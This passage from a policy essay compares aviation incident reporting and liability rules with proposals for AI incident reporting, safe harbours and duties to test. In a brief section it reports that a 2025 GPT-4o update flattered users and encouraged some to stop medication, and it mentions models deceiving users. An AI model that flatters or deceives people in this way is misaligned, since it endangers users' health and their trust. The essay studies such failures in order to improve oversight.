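The FAA, which made these promises, also punishes pilots, so in August 1975 it agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports instead. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else can report a danger to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, keeps no copy of it, and deletes other details that could reveal who was involved. The FAA says NASA has never breached this confidentiality. ASRS says the professional staff who read the reports are retired controllers, mechanics,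 and active and retired pilots.

The reporter also gets limited protection from penalties. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets all of these conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
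- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day she became aware of it or should have.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. The FAA can also act on anything it learns from another source. If a pilot lands on the wrong runway and reports it to NASA, and the control tower tells the FAA, the FAA can record a violation against her but not punish her for it. This waiver of punishment is also narrower than the early promise, because it covers only people who sent in a report themselves, not everyone involved.

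The rules exclude accidents, so the waiver mostly covers events in which nobody was seriously hurt, and few people lose a claim for damages because of it. In any case, the waiver applies only to the FAA's own penalties.

### The evidence that protection increases reporting

The American system receives many reports. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an account of its first quarter under NASA, counts 1,464 reports, of which 1,407 contained safety information. Staff sent 130 alerts about possible hazards and received responses to 108 of them. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes how the number of reports later grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, puts the total for 2017 at 94,302.

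This growth is weak evidence that protection works, because air traffic has also increased, filing a report has become easier, and organisations can now send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems. AOPA also says that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking rules, so immunity cannot explain those, although confidentiality might.

Denmark provides better evidence because its rules changed abruptly twice. In 1997 a freedom-of-information request forced the regulator to reveal the contents of its incident reports. Operators complained, and Christensen says that by 1998 reports had fallen to half their 1996 number. In August 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory, made it illegal for officials to disclose the reports, and barred prosecution based on them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003),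 a paper for an ICAO conference, states that reports about flight operations rose by more than 75% in the first two years. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and later averaged about 3,700 a year.

The increase is weaker evidence than the earlier fall, when disclosure seems to have been the main thing that changed. Denmark introduced all three changes at once, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from protection and how much from compulsion. The comparison may also start from an unusually low point. If reports had fallen from 100 in 1996 to 50 in 1998 and stayed there until the reform, a 75% increase would have brought them to about 88, still below their level before the disclosure. The two sources may also not count exactly the same kind of report.

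The Netherlands had a similar experience with prosecution. In 1998 a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, linked the case to a 50% drop, apparently in incident reports. Eurocontrol was campaigning against such prosecutions, so its figure warrants some caution. FlightGlobal later reported Eurocontrol's opinion that a lack of legal protection was to blame for poor reporting across Europe.

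None of these comparisons has a control group. Together they make it fairly likely that exposure reduces reporting, but they are far weaker evidence about how much a promise of protection increases it.

More reports are valuable only if someone acts on them. Danish analysts noticed many cases of aircraft entering runways without permission, and traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. The regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. In Christensen's figures, cases in private flying rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The initial rise may simply mean that the campaign prompted more people to report, a common problem with such counts.

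### Reports from people affected by AI

Most ASRS reports come from professionals describing their own work. An AI counterpart could also collect reports from people a system has harmed, who usually have made no mistake themselves. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a proposal first posted in June 2025, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that such reports should become a regular part of testing after release.

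Under their plan, people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences with it, and an administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns. If a pattern meets a condition, the administrator takes the action tied to that condition. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation using the system, or an outside body such as a government agency or nonprofit.

The design is based partly on ASRS and partly on VAERS, the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, since some people would have developed it anyway. But if such reports become much more frequent than usual, officials have a reason to investigate. Dai and colleagues give a similar example for software that writes up doctors' appointments. One wrong note could be a chance error, but many reports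 might show that the software tends to make errors when a patient has to take medicines on a schedule.

Users already do some of this informally. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter people and encourage some to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and the company reversed the change about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that social media favours problems that are funny or shocking. A fault that affects a few hundred people with an uncommon illness might never get noticed. Public databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap, because they mostly collect news stories about many different systems.

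The proposal could serve both purposes of a safety evaluation. In the ChatGPT example, reports of flattery lead OpenAI to restore an earlier version and review its tests. In another, a nonprofit collects complaints about a bank's lending algorithm, finds that it rejects financially healthy Black applicants more often, and uses the evidence to start a discrimination case. Which purpose prevails could depend on who runs the reporting system. A developer that runs it can fix faults quickly, but also controls the evidence that it knew about them.

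Dai and colleagues knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI. They mentioned two related proposals from 2025, one by Longpre and colleagues for disclosing flaws in AI systems and one by Gailmard and colleagues that draws on reporting systems in public health and transport. All of these would help an investigator find a pattern but would not establish why a particular model failed.

Some measures in force in 2026 resemble parts of the aviation model. California's SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, which guards against the kind of disclosure that apparently halved reporting in Denmark, but the reports go to the state without an intermediary like NASA. The federal GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse also depends on legal protections, but it deals with software flaws, and a model that gives dangerous medical advice may not have a software flaw.

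### What an AI investigator would lack

A government that wanted an AI counterpart to the NTSB would have to supply several things that aviation investigators already have. These investigators start from a design that a regulator has examined. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) notes that aviation software must meet standards such as DO-178C, which require developers to document each stage of the software's life so that authorities can audit it. If an aircraft behaves strangely, an investigator can compare what it did with what its makers said it would do. A language model has no comparable specification, and its developer may have changed it several times since the incident.

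The evidence is also easier to secure in aviation. Airliners carry recorders, and an investigator can take control of the recorders and the wreckage. Under Title 49, anyone who knowingly conceals or withholds part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years. Most evidence about an AI incident is on the developer's computers, where routine deletion can destroy it before anyone outside the company knows what happened. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack worked at OpenAI's invitation and within limits agreed with the company.

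Under Annex 13, aircraft manufacturers' experts can take part in accident investigations, since they often understand the aircraft best. They can examine wreckage, attend meetings and help interpret the recordings, but they work under the control of the investigator in charge and cannot reveal findings without the investigating country's consent. An AI board could use a developer's engineers in the same way, provided the board decided which questions to ask.

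Fact and conclusion would be harder to separate for AI. A flight recorder measures airspeed, but deciding whether a model "tried to deceive" its user partly requires interpreting a transcript. Even a count of how often it did so may depend on another AI model's grading. An AI board could partly address this by including the transcripts and grading rules in its factual report, so that each side's experts could do their own count.

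*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation as an industry where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting together make information more reliable than private incentives would. A country that adopted only protected reporting for AI would leave out mandatory disclosure and independent audits, which AI companies are likely to find less comfortable.

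### Whether protection would shield AI companies

The families of people killed in an air crash can sue the airline and the manufacturer under well-developed law, using factual reports and documents from discovery. Their case is weaker without the board's opinion, but they have other ways to prove it. People harmed by AI can't yet count on such law or evidence. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, and its revised product liability rules are only now taking effect. American courts haven't yet settled whether a chatbot is a product. Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy about testing and safety measures at AI companies makes liability hard to establish. If legislators protected incident information now, they might keep it out of the cases that would settle what developers owe the public.

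The usual answer is to protect only the investigators' conclusions and voluntary reports. Logs, test results and emails would remain available to courts, as an airline's records are. The injured customer in the chatbot example would still get the March test and the email about it, because the developer created both before anyone reported an incident.

This answer is convincing for voluntary reports of near misses, since no victim loses evidence that would otherwise have existed. It also depends on careful drafting of the law. American railway law goes further than aviation law. Under *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, nobody can use a railway company's accident report against the company in a damages suit over the matters the report describes. If Congress wrote the same rule for AI, a person harmed because a developer's filter failed couldn't use the developer's account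 of the failure in a damages suit. The law would also need to require the developer to keep the underlying records and allow courts to obtain them separately.

The case for excluding a board's conclusions from court is weaker for AI at present than for aviation. An aviation plaintiff can hire a retired crash investigator to read the factual report and give an opinion on the cause. Few people outside the AI companies can explain why a particular model behaved as it did, and a family that sues may not be able to pay for such an expert or get the expert access to the model. The board's conclusion could be the only independent explanation. Developers might cooperate less if a jury could read it, but a board with the power to demand evidence would need their cooperation less.

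Employees may need protection more than their companies do. The ASRS waiver helps a pilot because the FAA could otherwise suspend her licence. An engineer at an AI company usually has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal, or a lawsuit for revealing trade secrets. A confidential channel to a body outside both the company and the enforcement agency would address part of that fear without reducing what the company owes to anyone it has harmed. Keeping the engineer anonymous could be difficult, though, because perhaps only five people saw a particular test result, whereas any of thousands of pilots might have reported a confusing runway.

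## Legal protection in exchange for testing and disclosure

Aviation rules protect reports filed after something has gone wrong. Legislators can also offer protection earlier, to a developer that tests its model and publishes what it finds before anyone is hurt. A rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions is called a safe harbour. Supporters want it to solve a problem created by liability, since a developer that records a flaw it finds has produced evidence against itself.

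### Reasons not to look, or not to write it down

A company can be liable for a danger it should have known about, but a plaintiff who can prove actual knowledge has a much stronger case. In California, for example, punitive damages require malice, oppression or fraud, and a company that read a warning and ignored it is far easier to accuse of malice than one that never tested for the danger. A bad test result can therefore make a later accident more expensive for the company, since plaintiffs can obtain the result in discovery.

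Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, described this mechanism in a 2023 blog post, *The 6D effect*. The six Ds stand for a "duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangers". Casper concluded that worried employees should write their concerns down, because a warning in an email gives the company a strong legal reason to deal with the danger. But managers who understand the effect have a reason to discourage such emails. Although an engineer can quickly record a problem they have already seen, a manager can prevent a test result from existing by refusing to pay for the test.

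Some evidence that people avoid creating records comes from the car industry. In 2014 the lawyer Anton Valukas reported to the board of General Motors on its long delay in recalling cars with faulty ignition switches. Some employees told his team that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. This is good evidence that staff will avoid recording a danger in writing, but weaker evidence that companies avoid tests, because General Motors already had reports of the fault.

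Nobody appears to have documented an AI developer cancelling a safety test for legal reasons, though such a decision would leave few traces. After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company published more test results on mental health and self-harm, not fewer. But by then it had other reasons to test, including public pressure, and it could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger.

### The arithmetic of testing

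An invented example shows when ignorance pays. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a particular flaw. A reliable test for the flaw costs $1 million, and a fix costs $70 million. If the flaw stays in the model, the developer expects to pay $50 million in damages if it didn't know about the flaw and $100 million if it did. Its average costs are:

- **not testing:** 20% of $50 million, or $10 million
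- **testing, and fixing any flaw:** $1 million plus 20% of $70 million, or $15 million
- **testing, and leaving any flaw:** $1 million plus 20% of $100 million, or $21 million

A developer that cares only about these costs will not test, because a bad result would lead it to pay for the fix. The fix would cost $70 million, which is less than $100 million in damages.

If the fix cost less than $45 million, testing and fixing would be cheaper than not testing, even with the higher damages for a known flaw. So the problem is worst for flaws that are expensive to remove, such as those that require retraining the model. A developer that can fix a flaw with a simple filter has much less reason to avoid finding it.

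Legislators could change the developer's choice by making the developer pay the full $100 million in damages whether or not it knew, or by giving it full immunity if it tests and discloses the result. The cheapest choice under each rule is in bold.

| Rule | Don't test | Test and fix | Test and leave the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages are higher if the developer knew | **$10m** | $15m | $21m |
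| Damages are $100m whether or not it knew | $20m | **$15m** | $21m |
| Full immunity after testing and disclosure | $10m | $15m | **$1m** |

If a developer owes the same damages whether or not it knew about a flaw, it tests its model and fixes the flaw. If testing and disclosure give it full immunity, it tests and publishes the result but leaves the flaw unfixed. It would do this even if the fix cost only $100,000, because fixing the flaw would no longer reduce the damages it owes. Customers might refuse to buy a model with a published flaw, which would give the developer another reason to fix it, but only if they read and understand the disclosure.

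Whether the fix in the example is worth its cost depends on how much the people harmed would lose. If they would lose $100 million and recover only half of it when they can't prove the developer knew of the danger, a $70 million fix is worth the money. If they would lose $50 million and the rest of the $100 million is punishment, the fix costs more than the harm it prevents, as far as anyone can put a price on injuries. In that case, making the developer pay the same amount whether or not it knew would push it to spend too much on prevention.

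California's rules on negligence and failure to warn already penalise developers for some kinds of ignorance. They work best for dangers that any competent developer would test for, and less well for an unusual flaw that only an expensive internal test could reveal.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a federal safe harbour in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act. The bill would make developers immune from civil liability for errors their AI products make when a "learned professional" uses them to serve a client. A learned professional is someone with a licence and a duty of care, such as a doctor or lawyer.

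Suppose a doctor follows an AI tool's advice and gives a patient too much of a drug. The patient could not sue the developer over the error if the developer had met the bill's conditions, but she could still sue the doctor. The bill would not affect a case like Raine's, because he used ChatGPT himself rather than through a professional. In the earlier pharmacy example, the bill could apply if a pharmacist consulted the chatbot, but not if a customer used it on the website.

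To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a "model specification" before release and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, evaluation methods, results, intended uses and limitations. The specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden system prompts and the guidance given to the people who rate its answers in training. The developer can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

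The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. People could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation under state law. A developer has 30 days to update the documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses the immunity only for harm that the delay causes.

These documents would help a hospital decide which tool to buy. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, presents the bill this way, saying professionals could make informed decisions and would remain responsible for their advice. A hospital whose doctors carried all the liability would have a strong reason to choose well-tested tools, which would give developers a commercial reason to test. But the hospital would need to tell good testing from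 bad, which was difficult even with the more detailed system cards of early 2025.

The bill also sets no minimum score and requires no particular test. A developer must describe its evaluations at least as rigorously as its peers do, but this standard applies more to the description than to the testing. The developer in the invented example could publish everything the bill requires without testing for the flaw. If professionals were the only users, its expected damages would then fall from $10 million to nothing, and it would have even less reason to spend $1 million on the test. If it did test, found the flaw and left it in, a court might call that reckless and deny it immunity. The bill would therefore remove the developer's liability for a flaw it hadn't tested for but might leave it liable for one it knew about, which is the opposite of the rule that gets the developer to test.

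The duty to update has a similar weakness. The 30 days run from the day the developer "discovers" a failure, so a developer that stops looking for failures after release has nothing to report. Courts could reduce this problem by treating it as reckless to skip a test that every competitor runs, but plaintiffs would still have to prove recklessness, which is harder than proving negligence.

The RISE Act has not progressed. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no action after its introduction, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. Its proposed effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

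### SB 813, from immunity to evidence

California considered a broader safe harbour and then removed most of it from the bill. Under the first version of SB 813, from March 2025, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of these certifiers.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit | Who could rely on it |
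|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | Developers, deployers and users |
| May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overcome | Developers |
| Signed September 2026 | The audit is relevant but does not decide the case | Any defendant |

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by California Senate Judiciary Committee staff for an April 2025 hearing, heavily criticized the March version of the bill. It describes a hypothetical company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the developer liable under the bill.

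The staff also pointed out that deployers would have a reason "not to examine the potential dangers" of a certified product. They would lose the protection only for intentional misconduct, and it is hard to prove that someone intended a harm they had deliberately avoided learning about. The bill would thus have extended the incentive problem to deployers, who are often the first to see a model fail in real use.

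If several certifiers had competed for customers, a developer could have chosen the most lenient. The attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's designation after a certified model caused significant harm, but that would not have helped the people already injured, because the defence depended on whether the model was certified on the day of the injury.

Supporters wanted standards that could change as fast as the technology. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, quotes Fathom comparing the proposed bodies to those that set accounting and cybersecurity standards. The comparison supports having private experts write standards, but it does little to justify immunity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff noted that a certificate could be valuable to developers simply because customers trusted it.

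In response, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that a court accepts until somebody disproves it. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), anyone could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This would have given developers little protection, because a plaintiff claiming negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and strict liability does not depend on care. The presumption would have helped a developer most at the start of a case, before the plaintiff had seen any internal documents.

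The committee held the bill on 23 May 2025, according to Plural Policy. When the bill moved again in January 2026, its listed provisions no longer included the presumption. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much-changed version on 9 September 2026.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations, which developers are not required to hire. An auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

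Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning of that clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause may change little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 bill, argued that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards as evidence of reasonable care.

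An audit could also hurt the company that paid for it. The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, but a plaintiff would want the jury to hear what the auditor found. Under the companion law, AB 1405, reports on audits for compliance with state law must include the results and the remedies for any deficiencies. If an auditor finds that a chatbot's self-harm filter fails in long conversations and the developer does nothing, the report would be strong evidence against the developer. This is sensible, since an audit helps only a company that acts on it. But a developer that expects bad findings can avoid them by not ordering an audit.

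### Riegel v. Medtronic

For medical devices, American law goes much further than the signed SB 813. A regulator's decision that a device is safe enough to sell can prevent an injured patient from suing its manufacturer.

In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The doctor inflated the balloon beyond the pressure stated on its label, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency surgery, and he and his wife later sued Medtronic in New York over the catheter's design, manufacture and labelling.

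The catheter had been through premarket approval, the most demanding review the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a device. A federal law of 1976 bars states from setting device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a jury verdict under state law counts as such a requirement. A jury that found the approved design unsafe would in effect be demanding a different one. The Riegels therefore lost their main claims, including those for negligence and strict liability.

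The ruling still lets a patient sue if the manufacturer departed from federal requirements, for example by building the device differently from the approved design. The court had earlier decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the law did not bar similar claims over a device the FDA had cleared through a shorter review because it resembled one already on sale. The court noted that full approval took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for the shorter review.

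Current government tests of AI models are a poor match for that precedent. The British AI Security Institute does not treat its tests as approval, and the American framework is secret and formally voluntary. The maker of an FDA-approved device also needs the agency's permission for any change that affects safety, whereas AI developers often change a model without renaming it. A comparable rule for AI would at least have to tie the protection to an exact version of the model and its safeguards, and give the reviewer the power to refuse approval.

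### Whether approval should settle later claims

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the court in *Riegel*, made a strong argument for treating a regulator's approval as final. A regulator can weigh the patients a device saved against those it injured, while a jury sees only the injured patient. The same could be true of a chatbot that gives good medical advice to a million people and dangerous advice to a few hundred. A developer could also face contradictory instructions if a regulator approved a design and a jury in another state condemned it.

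Approval might also encourage developers to be candid. A developer that knows the regulator's decision will be final can disclose its worst results and argue that the benefits outweigh the risks they show. If those results will be used against it for years, it has a reason to reveal as little as possible.

But a decision to allow a product does not settle who should pay for the injuries it causes. Suppose a regulator approves the pharmacy chatbot, correctly expecting about 3,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations, because the other answers prevent far more harm. Even if the approval is right, it could still be fair for the developer to compensate the people who got the dangerous answers. Under a rule like *Riegel*, they would have to pay for their own injuries, while everybody else benefits from the product.

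A forecast can also be wrong, since a system with a perfect score on 200 test conversations could still fail thousands of times in use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff argued that no certification process can anticipate every risk of a complex system in open-ended use. The developer also usually knows more than the certifier and supplies much of the evidence. If protection depends on the certificate alone, a developer can benefit from a mistake it helped cause. Any such law should therefore withdraw the protection if the developer withheld a relevant result, even if nobody can prove that the developer meant to deceive.

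For general-purpose models, the arguments against legal protection seem stronger at present, because testers don't know all the ways people will use the models and the models change too often. The case for protection is better for a narrow product with a fixed design and a known group of users, such as software that reads one kind of scan. An AI system that goes through full FDA approval as a medical device can already benefit from *Riegel*.

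### Presumptions, smaller penalties and duties to test

Legislators can give developers partial protection, between full immunity and none. A stronger presumption than the one in SB 813 could require the plaintiff to prove carelessness by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual. In return, the developer would have to deposit its full test results with an independent body before release and fix or justify every serious failure. The European Union instead uses presumptions against companies that withhold evidence a court has ordered them to disclose. Both kinds of presumption reward developers for having records, but neither by itself requires them to run tests.

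**Smaller penalties.** A law could reduce damages for a developer that tested for a flaw and disclosed it. In the invented example, this doesn't work, because any discount large enough to get the developer to test is also large enough to make it leave the flaw in. Testing and leaving the flaw costs less than not testing only if damages for a known flaw fall below $45 million, but the developer has no financial reason to fix the flaw once those damages fall below $70 million.

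The discount has to depend on the developer fixing the problems it finds. The Environmental Protection Agency has applied this principle to polluters since 1995 under its audit policy. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the law, and the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. In the invented example, a reward worth more than $5 million for testing and fixing would change the developer's decision.

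A duty to test makes it more expensive not to test. If the developer had to pay a $6 million fine for skipping the test, not testing would cost $16 million on average. Testing and fixing would still cost $15 million, and leaving a known flaw would cost $21 million, so the developer would test and fix. The fine can be much smaller than the possible damages because it only has to cover the $5 million the developer would otherwise save by skipping both the test and the fix. The higher damages for a known flaw then give the developer a reason to act on the result.

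Support for mandatory testing and audits has grown. *SB 813 (McNerney)*, a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. It also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called in June for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, with officials able to block a release. In Illinois, annual audits will start in 2028, and the attorney general will have access to the reports.

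California legislators have repeatedly removed audit requirements from AI bills before passing them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, early versions of SB 53 and the state's companion chatbot law included an audit requirement. Industry groups objected that the field had almost no qualified auditors and no agreed standards. That was a fair objection to an immediate requirement, and SB 813 and AB 1405 partly address it by setting up a system for choosing auditors. In an executive order on 18 September, Newsom moved the deadline for the criteria forward to May 2027.

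A duty to test can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, and a company can satisfy it with an easy test. Legislators would have to let regulators revise the required tests, as OpenAI and others have had to revise their own. Holding developers liable for dangers they should have known about would still give them a reason to look for ones that no regulator has listed.

A duty to test also would not stop a company from discussing the results only in meetings where nobody takes notes. Outside auditors make it harder to avoid a written record because they write their own report. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 requires them to keep this report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, so a court could obtain a copy that the developer cannot delete.
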